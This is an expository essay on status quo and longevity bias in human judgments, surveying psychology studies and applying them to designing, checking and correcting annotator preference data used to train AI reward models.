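The results of all these comparisons have possible explanations other than status quo bias. People may have chosen the arrangement they live under (self-selection), or they may have learned something useful from living with it. They may also have talked themselves into liking what they cannot avoid (rationalisation). And a real practice has many familiar details that an imagined one lacks.

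### Describing a practice as old or new

In 2009 the psychologist Christian Crandall and colleagues published a study of whether Americans accept torture more readily when they think it is a long-standing practice. A researcher's blog post, *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), describes the two accounts of torture used in the study. One presented it as something American soldiers had long done, and the other presented it as unique to the War on Terror. Respondents who read the first account viewed torture more favourably. *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* (Sotis, Allena and colleagues, 2021) reports that they also saw it as more justifiable and more effective.

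Both versions described torture as something that happens, so the study measured the effect of a long history rather than the effect of existence. People show longevity bias if they take a practice's long history as evidence that it is good. But the higher ratings for effectiveness suggest that people made the more ordinary inference that soldiers would not keep using a method that failed.

Beliefs about effectiveness can change support for torture. The 2013 blog post reports an experiment in which people supported torture more after reading that it had helped to locate Osama bin Laden than after reading that it had not. The British Psychological Society describes research in which support fell when people learned that torture was likely to be ineffective. People also have concerns other than effectiveness. Political Violence at Glance's *Stop Trying to Convince Americans that Torture Doesn’t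 Work* (2022) reports that 61% of participants in one survey objected that a month was too long to deprive someone of sleep. Fewer than 35% chose the other answers, which included the objection that torture this prolonged would be useless against an imminent attack.

A researcher could find out how much of the effect came from beliefs about effectiveness by stating the same success rate for torture in both versions. The two versions should also refer to the same war, because some respondents may have reacted to the War on Terror rather than to the novelty of the practice.

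Eidelman, Pattershall and Crandall, who also ran the 2009 existence-bias experiment on degree requirements, tried to rule out such explanations one at a time in *Longer is better* (2010). Students preferred an existing degree requirement to an alternative, and the preference was stronger when the requirement had been in place for longer. Loss aversion could explain this, since a change would mean giving something up, so the next experiment didn't ask students to choose between options. As Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition* describes, 91 students read a short essay about acupuncture that said it was 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years old. They rated acupuncture more favorably the older they thought it was.

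Those students may have reasoned that a useless treatment would not have lasted 2,000 years. The researchers then chose things whose age should matter less. They showed 29 students a little-known abstract painting by Max Beckmann, with a line of text dating it to either 1905 or 2005. Students who read the earlier date found it more pleasing. Students also thought an oak tree was more beautiful when they believed it was older. In the last experiment, people who read that a European chocolate first went on sale in 1937 thought it tasted better than people who read that it first went on sale in 2003.

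The painting result comes from very few people. An abstract painting would also have been far more original in 1905 than in 2005, which is a reason to admire it but not to find it pleasant to look at. In the chocolate experiment, people might have expected a product sold since 1937 to taste good because it must have pleased many customers, and expectations can affect taste. According to Newswise, when the researchers asked people to explain their ratings, nobody spontaneously mentioned other people's preferences. But nobody mentioned the time on the market either, although it had affected the ratings, so the explanations cannot rule out that the chocolate's presumed popularity influenced people.

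Sotis and colleagues' own experiment on COVID-19 vaccine passes gives better evidence on that point. They randomly divided 4,000 Americans into four groups, all of which read about a pass for international travel. One group also learned that some countries already required proof of vaccination against yellow fever, another learned that only a third of Americans opposed the new pass, and another learned both facts. The yellow fever precedent made people think the pass more important and, on four of five measures, less unfair. Learning that few Americans opposed the pass also made it seem more important, but not less unfair. So the precedent probably did more than suggest that other people approved.

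The precedent was also relevant information, because it showed that border officials could run such a scheme. The people who read about it also saw a picture of the yellow fever certificate, which may have made the new pass easier to imagine. The study shows that mentioning a precedent can raise support for a rule, but not that the people it persuaded were biased.

### People who prefer what is new

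*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change tended to favour long-standing or widespread things, while people who accept change did the opposite. It also reports a reanalysis of data from an earlier study, in which the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican. Party is only a rough proxy for resistance to change, since Republicans and Democrats disagree about much else.

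Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, found that people differ in how strongly they equate long existence with being good and right. These differences predicted how people explained social inequality and how legitimate they thought it was.

As with the label "current", opposite reactions can cancel out. Suppose annotators rate a storage rule on a 100-point scale, and half of them read that the rule is 20 years old. If 60% of annotators resist change and rate the old rule 10 points higher, while 40% welcome change and rate it 10 points lower, the average effect is:

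(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 points

A pool of annotators with the proportions reversed would appear to slightly prefer new rules. Researchers should therefore measure openness to change before they mention any rule, and report the two groups' results separately.

### From what is typical to what ought to be

Tworek and Cimpian (2016) suggest why people might take a common practice to be a good one. When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us think first of the beauty of roses rather than of history or commerce. One actual reason is that businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk in February. If the beauty of roses explains the custom, the custom seems obvious and even necessary, and people can then easily conclude that they ought to give roses.

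In Tworek and Cimpian's first study, 122 American adults read factual reports about six common habits, such as eating pizza and driving to work, and rated whether things should be that way. People who preferred explanations based on a thing's own features were more likely to approve of the habits. The correlation was modest (0.30), but it held after the researchers adjusted for education, intelligence, political views and belief in a just world.

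These people might simply have been more willing to approve of anything. A second study tested this by asking about both typical behaviour, such as giving roses, and atypical behaviour, such as giving sweaters. People who more strongly preferred explanations based on a thing's own features were more approving of the typical behaviour only, and a replication found the same pattern. Another study, in which the typical and atypical behaviours were closer in popularity, did not find it, so the pattern may not hold for a rule that only slightly more than half of companies follow.

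Tworek and Cimpian then tried to change people's explanations. Some of the 267 adults rated statements that gave outside explanations, such as one attributing the shape of books and money to historical accident. Others rated similar statements that gave no explanation. Everyone then judged the six habits from the first study. Approval averaged 5.45 on a nine-point scale in the first group and 5.78 in the second. The difference is small, and both groups leaned towards approval.

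Tworek and Cimpian acknowledge that the outside explanations may also have made people more sceptical in general. An experiment with 48 children aged four to seven is more specific, because the children heard explanations of the same facts they then judged. For example, a child might hear that brides wear white because white is very bright, or because an important queen once wore it. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged 0.74 after explanations based on inherent features, such as brightness, and 0.66 after explanations based on history.

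An AI survey could give a historical explanation of this kind instead of describing a coin toss. For example, some annotators could read that a company keeps chat logs for 30 days because its first storage contract happened to run for a month.

### People who live under different rules

Reading a sentence about a rule's history is a weak substitute for living under the rule for years. The Californian electricity survey that Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo published in 1991 compared customers who had lived with different levels of service reliability. Bostrom and Ord report that 60.2% of customers with high-reliability service preferred it, compared with 5.8% of customers without it. For low-reliability service, the figures were 58.3% and 5.7%. If the two groups had similar tastes and needs, gaps this large would be strong evidence of a status quo effect.

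Few people choose a home for its electricity supply, so self-selection is probably not the main explanation. But the groups could differ in income or in how many people worked from home. Learning is also plausible, since customers with frequent power cuts knew how bad a cut was, while the others had to guess. Customers used to cuts might also have rationalised them by telling themselves that reliable power was a luxury.

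The question also influenced answers by labelling each group's own service as the status quo. A researcher could remove that label for a random half of each group. Suppose 60% of high-reliability customers chose their own service with the label and 45% chose it without. The label would account for 15 percentage points, and the remaining preference would have to come from experience, equipment, taste or attachment. Customers who had just moved from one area to the other would help to separate these causes. If they soon preferred the service at their new address, their long-standing tastes could not explain that preference.

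Age provides another comparison, because people don't choose when they are born. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies with 2,454 adults, in which people's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. Participants viewed technologies that predated their earliest memories more favourably than those whose arrival they could remember.

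*Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher* (Wu, 2025) describes one of the studies, an experiment with aerogel, a very light material that few people know about. Respondents read that it was invented either 15 years before or 15 years after they were born, so someone born in 2000 would read 1985 or 2015. People rated aerogel's effect on society more favourably when they read the earlier date. Experience cannot explain the difference, because respondents had no personal history with aerogel. The earlier date also made the material 30 years older, so longevity bias can explain it.

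The results for real technologies are hard to interpret for a related reason:

age at invention = present age − years since the invention

Among people judging the same technology, those who were older when it was invented are also older now, and may be warier of technology in general. When one person judges several technologies, those that arrived later in the person's life are also newer, and their dangers may be less well understood. A sudden drop in ratings for technologies that arrived just after people's earliest memories would be harder to explain by either general wariness or poorly understood dangers.

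Chatbot users usually choose their product, so self-selection is a bigger problem for an AI survey. Suppose one company keeps logs for 10 days and another for 90, and 20% of the first company's users prefer 90 days, compared with 65% of the second's. People who care about privacy may have picked the first company for its short limit. A researcher could repeat the comparison among office workers whose employers chose the chatbot for them. If the gap fell from 45 points to 25, self-selection would probably explain much of the difference. The researcher could then give both groups the same facts about fraud and data leaks under each limit. A further fall would suggest that the groups had learned different things from experience.

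### The same people before and after a change

Comparing the same people's judgments before and after a rule changes removes most differences in background and taste. Stockholm is a well-known case of opinion changing, though the evidence does not come from a single panel of respondents. From January to July 2006, the city tested a congestion charge, a fee for driving into or out of the centre at busy times. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but a narrow majority of the city's voters supported it in a referendum that September.

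The trial had ended by then, so nobody was paying the charge on the day of the vote. If voters had simply favoured whatever was in force that day, they would have rejected the charge. Learning from the trial seems a better explanation, although some people may have got used to the charge and still thought of it as normal. The voters may also not have been the same people who answered the earlier polls.

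A company that plans to cut its storage limit from 30 days to 10 could run a stronger study. It could question the same users before announcing the change, again after the announcement but before the change took effect, and a third time a year later. Users of a similar chatbot whose limit stays at 30 days would show how much opinion was moving anyway. Support for a 10-day limit might develop like this:

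| | Before the announcement | After the announcement | A year after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that cuts its limit | 40% | 48% | 58% |
| Company that keeps its limit | 40% | 41% | 44% |

Support rose by 18 points where the rule changed and by 4 where it did not, so the change accounts for about 14 points:

(58 − 40) − (44 − 40) = 14

Half of this, (48 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 7 points, came from the announcement alone, before anyone had lived with the new limit, so experience cannot explain it. Rationalisation can explain it, because users who know that a change is coming may start to look for its good side. But some users may also have inferred that the company had a good reason for the decision. The company could check this by telling some users that a new storage contract had forced the change.

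The other 7 points could come from learning. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, argue that personal experience with a new technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Chatbot users may likewise fear that a shorter limit will let fraudsters escape, and then find that it does not. To test this, the first survey could ask users how much fraud they expected, and the last could ask how much they thought there had been. If support rose only among users who found less fraud than they had expected, learning would be the best explanation. If it rose just as much among users who had predicted the result correctly, the cause would be something else, such as habit.

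Some users may also answer the first survey expecting to lose old conversations they want to keep. If the company later provides an easy way to save them, these users' second opinion will be about a better policy than the one they had imagined. The first survey should describe the saving feature, or at least ask people what they expect to lose.

Self-selection can return if unhappy users leave. Suppose 150 of 1,000 users close their accounts during the year, and only 30 of them had supported the shorter limit. Of the 850 who remain, 370 supported it from the start. Support would appear to rise from 40% to about 44% even if nobody had changed their mind. The researcher should compare early and late answers from the same 850 people, and also try to question those who left.

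If the company later went back to 30 days, another survey would be useful. Users who had learned that the shorter limit worked well should still support it, as Stockholm's voters seem to have done with the charge. If their support returned to 30 days within a few months, they were probably favoring whichever rule was in force.

### A matched pair for an AI survey

Most developers cannot wait a year for a rule to change, and many of the practices that matter to them do not exist yet. They can instead ask about an existing practice and an invented one with the same stated harms, benefits and consent. For example:

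| | Existing practice | Invented practice |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | An email provider's AI system reads incoming emails to look for fraud | A national postal service's AI system reads incoming paper letters to look for fraud |
| Benefit | Prevents 50 frauds a year per 100,000 customers | The same |
| Harm | Delays 200 genuine messages a year by one day | Delays 200 genuine letters a year by one day |
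| Consent | Customers agree when they sign up and can opt out at any time | The same |

The researcher randomly assigns each annotator one of the two descriptions and asks how acceptable the practice is on a 100-point scale. Suppose emails score 72 and letters score 48, a gap of 24 points. The weak point of the design is that random assignment makes the two groups of annotators alike but not the two practices.

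Somebody has to open a paper letter before a machine can read it, and many people regard a sealed envelope as more private than an email. Annotators could object to reading letters for these reasons even if postal services had done it for a century. The table matches the practices on harm, benefit and consent but omits intrusion.

Annotators also fill in details that a description omits. The British Psychological Society's account of torture research refers to the "hidden assumptions" in a scenario, and reports that support for torture rose when people learned that the suspect was guilty of planting a bomb. Annotators know from experience that nobody at their email company laughs over their messages, but they may imagine a room full of clerks laughing over letters. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* raises the possibility that people rely on ready-made scripts in familiar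 situations and pay more attention to the stated details in unfamiliar ones. If so, the same sentence about delayed messages could count more heavily against the invented practice.

The researcher can reduce this problem by describing the invented practice in more detail, including who opens the letters and what happens to the copies. A small group of annotators could first read each description and write down anything they had to assume. If many mention the clerks, the researcher should specify in both descriptions whether any human reads the contents.

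### Independent raters and more pairs

Independent raters can check how well the two practices match. They should come from the same population as the annotators but should not judge whether the practices are acceptable. They would rate each practice on the seriousness of its harm, the size of its benefit, how freely customers consent, how intrusive it is and how easily they can picture it. Suppose the two practices get similar scores on everything except intrusion, where emails score 40 out of 100 and letters 60. The researcher could then look for a closer pair or use many pairs to estimate how much intrusion matters.

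With 20 pairs, the researcher can plot the gap in acceptability against the difference in intrusion and fit a straight line. The result might be:

gap in favour of the existing practice = 6 + 0.9 × extra intrusion of the invented practice

For the letters, the line predicts 6 + (0.9 × 20) = 24 points. Intrusion would account for 18 of them. The other 6 are the estimated gap for a pair that raters consider equally intrusive.

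However, the raters may have the same bias as the annotators. If they find email scanning less intrusive only because they are used to it, adjusting for their ratings removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. It helps to ask the raters more factual questions, such as how many people see the message and whether the customer can tell that someone has opened it. The researcher could also set both practices in an unnamed country and tell the raters that neither is in use there. The raters would still know about email scanning at home, but would have less reason to treat it as normal.

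More annotators will not fix a poorly matched pair. If 10,000 people compare emails with letters, the researcher will measure a difference very precisely, but it may have nothing to do with which practice exists. Using more pairs does help, provided that some mismatches favor the existing practice and others favor the hypothetical one. To see how large the mismatches usually are, the researcher could build some pairs from two existing practices. Since both practices exist, any gap between their ratings must come from something else.

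If these gaps have a standard deviation of about 10 points, a 6-point gap between one existing practice and one invented practice would mean little. Across 20 pairs, mismatches of that size would usually produce an average gap of less than about 4.5 points (2 × 10 ÷ √20), so an average gap of 6 points would be harder to dismiss.

Some mismatches favour the existing practice in nearly every pair, so averaging across pairs does not remove them. Real practices have usually survived legal challenges and practical problems, while annotators have only the researcher's word that invented ones work. Researchers could state in both descriptions that a two-year trial confirmed the figures, and ask annotators in the survey whether they believed it.

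Using an obscure real practice avoids much of the difficulty of matching an existing practice with a hypothetical one. For example, few people know how their bank's software screens payments, so a researcher can describe one real screening method to all annotators and tell only a random half that banks already use it. Both groups then judge the same practice with the same details. This works only for practices that annotators don't recognise, so the researcher should ask them afterwards whether they had heard of the practice.

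## Checking preference datasets and deciding what to do with flagged judgments

Telling a random half of annotators that banks already use a screening method requires collecting new judgments, but a developer may already hold many thousands of old ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) say in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets open to outside analysis usually contain the prompts, the two answers to each prompt and the annotator's choice. These datasets often include the time of each choice, but less reliably the annotator's identity.

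A status quo effect is hard to detect with so little information. Suppose a developer finds 2,000 comparisons in which one answer defends an existing rule and the other recommends changing it, and annotators chose the defence in 65% of them. The annotators may have favoured whatever exists, but the existing rules may be better, or the model that wrote the answers may write more persuasively about rules that appeared often in its training data.

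The recorded times help if a rule changed while annotators were working. If they judged the same two answers before and after a company cut its storage limit from 30 days to 10, the developer could see whether support for 10 days rose once it became the rule. Few datasets will contain such a change, and most can at best show whether annotators give stable answers.

### Similar questions with different answers

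Ghafouri and colleagues tested this stability in two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes the first, PRISM, in which 1,500 people from many countries gave feedback on chatbot answers, often about controversial subjects. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers searched for pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning. A language model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, and the researchers calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, because it had no closer matches. They called a pair inconsistent if one annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the differences they found within annotators.

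By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Neither figure measures only errors. The annotator had rated the same answer both times in only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases, so in many of the others the annotator may have had good reason to score two different answers differently. An appendix reports that 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

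The PluriHarms figure has a different problem, because two similar prompts may differ in harm by design. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and the final 150 prompts could include two versions of the same request. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher judged only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, the researcher expected annotators to rate one prompt as more harmful, and they did so in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases.

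The three equivalent pairs give better evidence. They produced 281 comparisons, and in 16.7% of them the annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where bank executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
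| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many annotators gave inconsistent answers about the app, but their differences almost cancelled out, leaving the two averages only about one point apart. For the reactor, the averages differ by 15 points, so the wording shifted answers mostly in one direction. Some annotators may also have thought the first reactor request really was more dangerous, in which case the two prompts were not equivalent.

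Ghafouri and colleagues then gave 15 people two pairs of reworded requests. Two of them (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute much of the instability to non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions had little connection with the answers they gave when asked again.

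In 44 of the PRISM cases, an annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of the 14, an annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like mistakes about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

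The researchers based this classification on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so they unsurprisingly classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar remarks as non-attitudes. Inattention could also explain some of these cases, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that they still found inconsistency among annotators who passed attention checks.

A person with no opinion about a greeting has no existing rule to default to, so their scores may vary, while someone with no opinion about data storage can choose the existing rule and give the same answer every time.

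### What filtering does to the results

To see whether instability matters for training, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator. They divided the variance of the person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators, those with lower ratios, gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts.

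The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one. A rater who separates mild privacy problems from serious ones will give varied ratings within that theme, and so may look less consistent than a rater who calls everything harmful. The 13-point difference could partly reflect this.

The 18.6% may also overstate the effect of filtering. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe repeated samples of five annotators, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Majority verdicts changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when the samples came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The headline figure seems to add the results of these two opposite filters, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. That is still enough to matter, but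 the paper leaves open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

Filtering out annotators who change their answers could strengthen a status quo effect. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 annotators always choose 30-day storage because it is the current rule, while 20% of the other 700 change their answer when a researcher repeats the question. Dropping those who change removes 140 people, all from the 700, and raises the share who follow the current rule from 30% to about 35%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid answer, since a person can apply the wrong standard consistently.

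### A changed mind or a noisy answer

Unstable answers are common even when the stakes are high and annotators take their time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their details in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

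People departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time on controversial choices, and less than 1% of the time on the uncontroversial choices in the second study. Only five of the 52 people never did so. Haste does not seem to have been the cause, because people in the second study took longer when they departed from their usual answer. Answers were less stable when the two patients seemed about equally deserving by the person's own standards, which the researchers estimated from that person's other choices.

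Some of these people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied the question with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated kidney choices, depending on the choice. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person was weighing the patients' details differently over time:

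| | Stable weighing of details | Changing weighing of details |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Changing answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on. They might have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they might have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should use the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from people's choices alone and also need their reasons.

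The same uncertainty affects repeated questions about a current rule. An annotator who defends 30-day storage in March and rejects it in April may have thought of a new objection, or may never have had a firm view. In the kidney studies, choosing either patient did not mean keeping the status quo, so the studies estimate ordinary instability in people's judgments but not status quo bias.

### Designing a check for a new collection

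A developer starting a new collection can include the comparison that old datasets lack. Suppose it plans to collect 10,000 preference judgments on chatbot answers. Two people first go through the prompts separately and mark those with a status quo. They should mark a prompt if it or one of its answers mentions a current rule, or if annotators will know the usual practice without a reminder. For example, they would mark a question about how long to keep chat logs, but not a choice between two poems.

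If they mark 800 comparisons, the developer can draw 39 of them at random and write three versions of each, as for the medical chatbot, again about an invented company. Rule A is current in the first version, rule B is current in the second, and there is no rule yet in the third. All three versions show the same two answers, in random order. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used part of this design to collect human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, with the same comparisons shown with and without a label.

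Some annotators should also see the same version of a question twice, so that the developer can measure how often people answer an identical question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's questions, with at least 20 others in between. They also recommend an "unsure" option, which people without an opinion can choose instead of endorsing the current rule.

How a developer scores the repeats affects how stable the answers look. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw some pairs of answers again after a long delay and in reversed order, and every second rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. On a preference scale, a one-point change can still turn a slight preference for A into no preference. When the choice is between two rules, the developer should count any reversal.

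Before collecting answers, the developer should publicly register its main comparison, which annotators it will exclude and how large an effect will lead it to act. Otherwise it could try many analyses and report the most striking. If it tested each of the 39 items separately at the usual 5% threshold, about two would seem to show an effect by chance even if the label never mattered.

### How many people each arm needs

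Suppose the developer wants to be able to tell 50% support for rule A in one arm from 60% in another. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula is:

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly different version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 people per arm is a sensible target, or 1,170 for three arms.

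The number of people needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 people per arm, while telling 50% from 70% takes about 90. Detecting a difference between two gaps takes more people than detecting a single gap of the same size. The developer would need about 780 people in each of four arms to find out whether a coin-toss explanation shrinks the label's effect by ten points.

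The 390 answers in each arm could all concern one item, or they could be spread across 39 items, with ten answers each. Spreading them shows the average effect across many items, which is more useful for judging a whole dataset, but ten answers per version are far too few to tell which items are affected.

Several answers from one person also give less information than the same number from different people. If each annotator stays in one arm and answers ten questions, and the correlation between any two of a person's answers is 0.2, the developer needs 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8 times as many answers, or about 1,090 per arm from 109 people. Varying the label at random from one question to the next largely avoids the problem, because each person's general leanings then affect all the arms equally.

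### Why a group effect cannot identify one annotator

If 60% of people choose rule A when it is the current rule and 50% choose it when rule B is current, then under the simplest assumptions of the earlier label calculation, only one in six of the 60% followed the label. A developer that discarded all their answers would lose five sincere preferences for every one that depended on the label.

Repeating the question with different labels gives more information about each annotator. Suppose an annotator answers 20 questions about different companies, and a random draw decides which rule is labeled current each time. An annotator who ignores the label will choose the current rule about ten times, whatever their opinions, because the draw doesn't depend on those opinions. They would choose it 15 or more times by chance only about 2% of the time.

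That is still a weak test of an individual. Among 1,000 annotators who all ignored the label, about 21 would reach 15 by chance. Someone who leans towards current rules, choosing them 60% of the time, would reach 15 in only about one of every eight sets of 20 questions. Even a 100-question test with a similar risk of false alarms would miss that person more than half the time. The developer can use these scores to estimate how much annotators vary, but should not use them to judge any one person.

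Repetition can also change the behaviour the developer wants to measure. As with the double reversal test, annotators may adjust their answers to look consistent, and those who notice the label moving may ignore it. Others may form a real opinion because they see the question repeatedly. Longer gaps between repeats make annotators less likely to remember their earlier answers, but also give them more time to change their minds.

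The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number. Suppose 25% of annotators change their choice when the label moves from rule A to rule B, with 18% switching from A to B and 7% from B to A. Random instability would produce about as many switches in each direction. The difference of 11 percentage points suggests a pull towards the label, provided that annotators who see the same version twice do not also drift towards B.

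### Asking again with reasons

As in the chat-log example, the developer can show annotators both versions and ask whether the current rule should make a difference. This is the only response to a flag that lets annotators defend their answers.

It favours people who are good at explaining themselves, though. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI model that would choose for them. The model predicted 74% of a person's later choices from 13 earlier ones, and 71% from the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to people's difficulty in writing down what they wanted.

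Views about rules may not be as easy or as hard to express as tastes in lotteries, but the risk is similar. An annotator might sincerely believe that a company should keep a harmless rule once users rely on it. This conservative view is reasonable, but if the annotator writes only "it's fine as it is", a strict reviewer will discard the answer as habit.

A further choice can help annotators who struggle to explain their judgments. The developer could describe one company whose users have planned around the current rule and another that adopted the same rule yesterday and has no users yet, then ask whether each should keep it. An annotator who keeps the rule only in the first case is probably thinking about the users, regardless of their written explanation.

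### Averaging over versions

Another option is to show each version to an equal number of annotators and combine the answers. Each rule then benefits from the label equally often, and nobody has to decide who is biased. But the average is not what people would choose without a label, as the earlier calculation showed.

It also cancels out the votes of an annotator who wants companies to keep rules that users rely on. That person chooses A when A is current and B when B is current, adding one vote to each side, as someone with no opinion would. If everyone held this view, the average would be an exact tie, and a developer might conclude that people don't care.

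The developer can avoid this by keeping each version's description in the prompt when it trains the reward model. The model can then learn that the better answer depends on what is already in place. But it will learn the same thing from annotators who favour any current rule for no reason, so the developer still has to find out whether its annotators had a reason for favouring the current rule.

### Estimating the effect and subtracting it

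A developer can also add the suspected bias to the formula for the reward model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this for biases such as favouring long answers. Their method assumes that each annotator compares answers by a perceived score:

perceived score = value of the answer + annotator's lean × (1 if the answer has the feature, 0 if not)

For status quo bias, the feature could be whether an answer defends the current rule. Training estimates the values and the leans together, then removes the leans.

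In one test, simulated annotators favoured answers signed with certain names. After ordinary training, the model used a favoured kind of signature 96% of the time, up from about half, and the correction removed 81–95% of that increase. With real annotators who preferred longer answers, the correction removed about half of the extra length. The researchers did not test the correction on status quo bias.

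The method has a limit that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Annotators' choices show how much each person leans compared with the others, but not how much they all lean together. Suppose three annotators add 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to the score of any answer that defends the current rule. Two explanations fit their choices equally well:

| | Real value of defending the current rule | Annotators' leans |
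|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | 0 | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Shared value, differing leans | 0.4 | −0.2, 0 and 0.2 |

The totals are the same in both rows, so collecting more choices will not distinguish between them. Changing the label at random shows that being current, rather than some other merit of the rule, caused the extra 0.4, but it does not show whether being current deserves any weight. Ferrara and colleagues call that decision normative, meaning that someone has to make it based on values.

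A developer that subtracts the whole shared lean adopts the first row. If the annotators sincerely value continuity, the correction removes a view they all hold. By default, the method also keeps the feature as common as it was in the model before this training, so a model that already defended existing rules too often would keep doing so.

### Giving flagged answers less weight

The simplest response is to drop flagged answers or give them less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes scaling each preference by how rational the annotator was likely to be when giving it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting by consistency or excluding annotators who fall below a threshold. Both approaches suit cases where a poor answer contains little information, such as random clicking. Answers flagged for a status quo effect are different because some may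 be carefully considered.

Dropping annotators can also change whose values the dataset represents. Li and colleagues found that liberal, male and more educated annotators tended to give lower harm ratings in PluriHarms, so a filter that removed more of any of these groups could raise the average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a consistency filter is less likely to cause this problem. A filter for status quo effects is riskier because people who resist change also tend to favour long-standing practices.

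Suppose 400 of 1,000 annotators are conservative, and the filter flags 30% of them and 10% of the others. Removing those 120 conservatives and 60 others lowers the conservative share from 40% to about 34%. Some of the 120 may have been following the status quo label, but others may have had reasons for valuing continuity that conservatives have long defended. Reweighting the remaining annotators to restore the 40% share would not bring those reasons back, because the conservatives who remain are the ones who care least about continuity.

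Developers sometimes drop mild preferences too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days. They often didn't prefer the same answer again if they had first called it only "slightly better", so the paper tested its models only on "much better" judgments. Dropping slight preferences makes sense when they are mostly noise. But if most supporters of a current rule like it mildly and most opponents dislike it strongly, dropping them could turn a majority for keeping the rule into a majority for changing it.

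However a developer handles flagged judgments, it should keep the original answers and the version each annotator saw. It can then train one reward model on the original answers and another on the adjusted ones, and compare their scores on questions about existing rules. If the scores barely differ, the choice of how to handle flagged judgments matters little. If they differ a lot, people should review the flagged answers before an automatic rule removes them.

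### Do the errors average out?

Individual mistakes cancel out in a large dataset, as many developers assume, only if they are as likely to go one way as the other. If 100 people answer a question on which opinion is evenly split, chance can move the result by ten points, but with 10,000 people it will seldom move it by more than one. If labeling one option as the status quo adds ten points to its support, that option will get about 60% with 100 people and almost exactly 60% with 10,000, so the larger survey will make the wrong figure look more certain.

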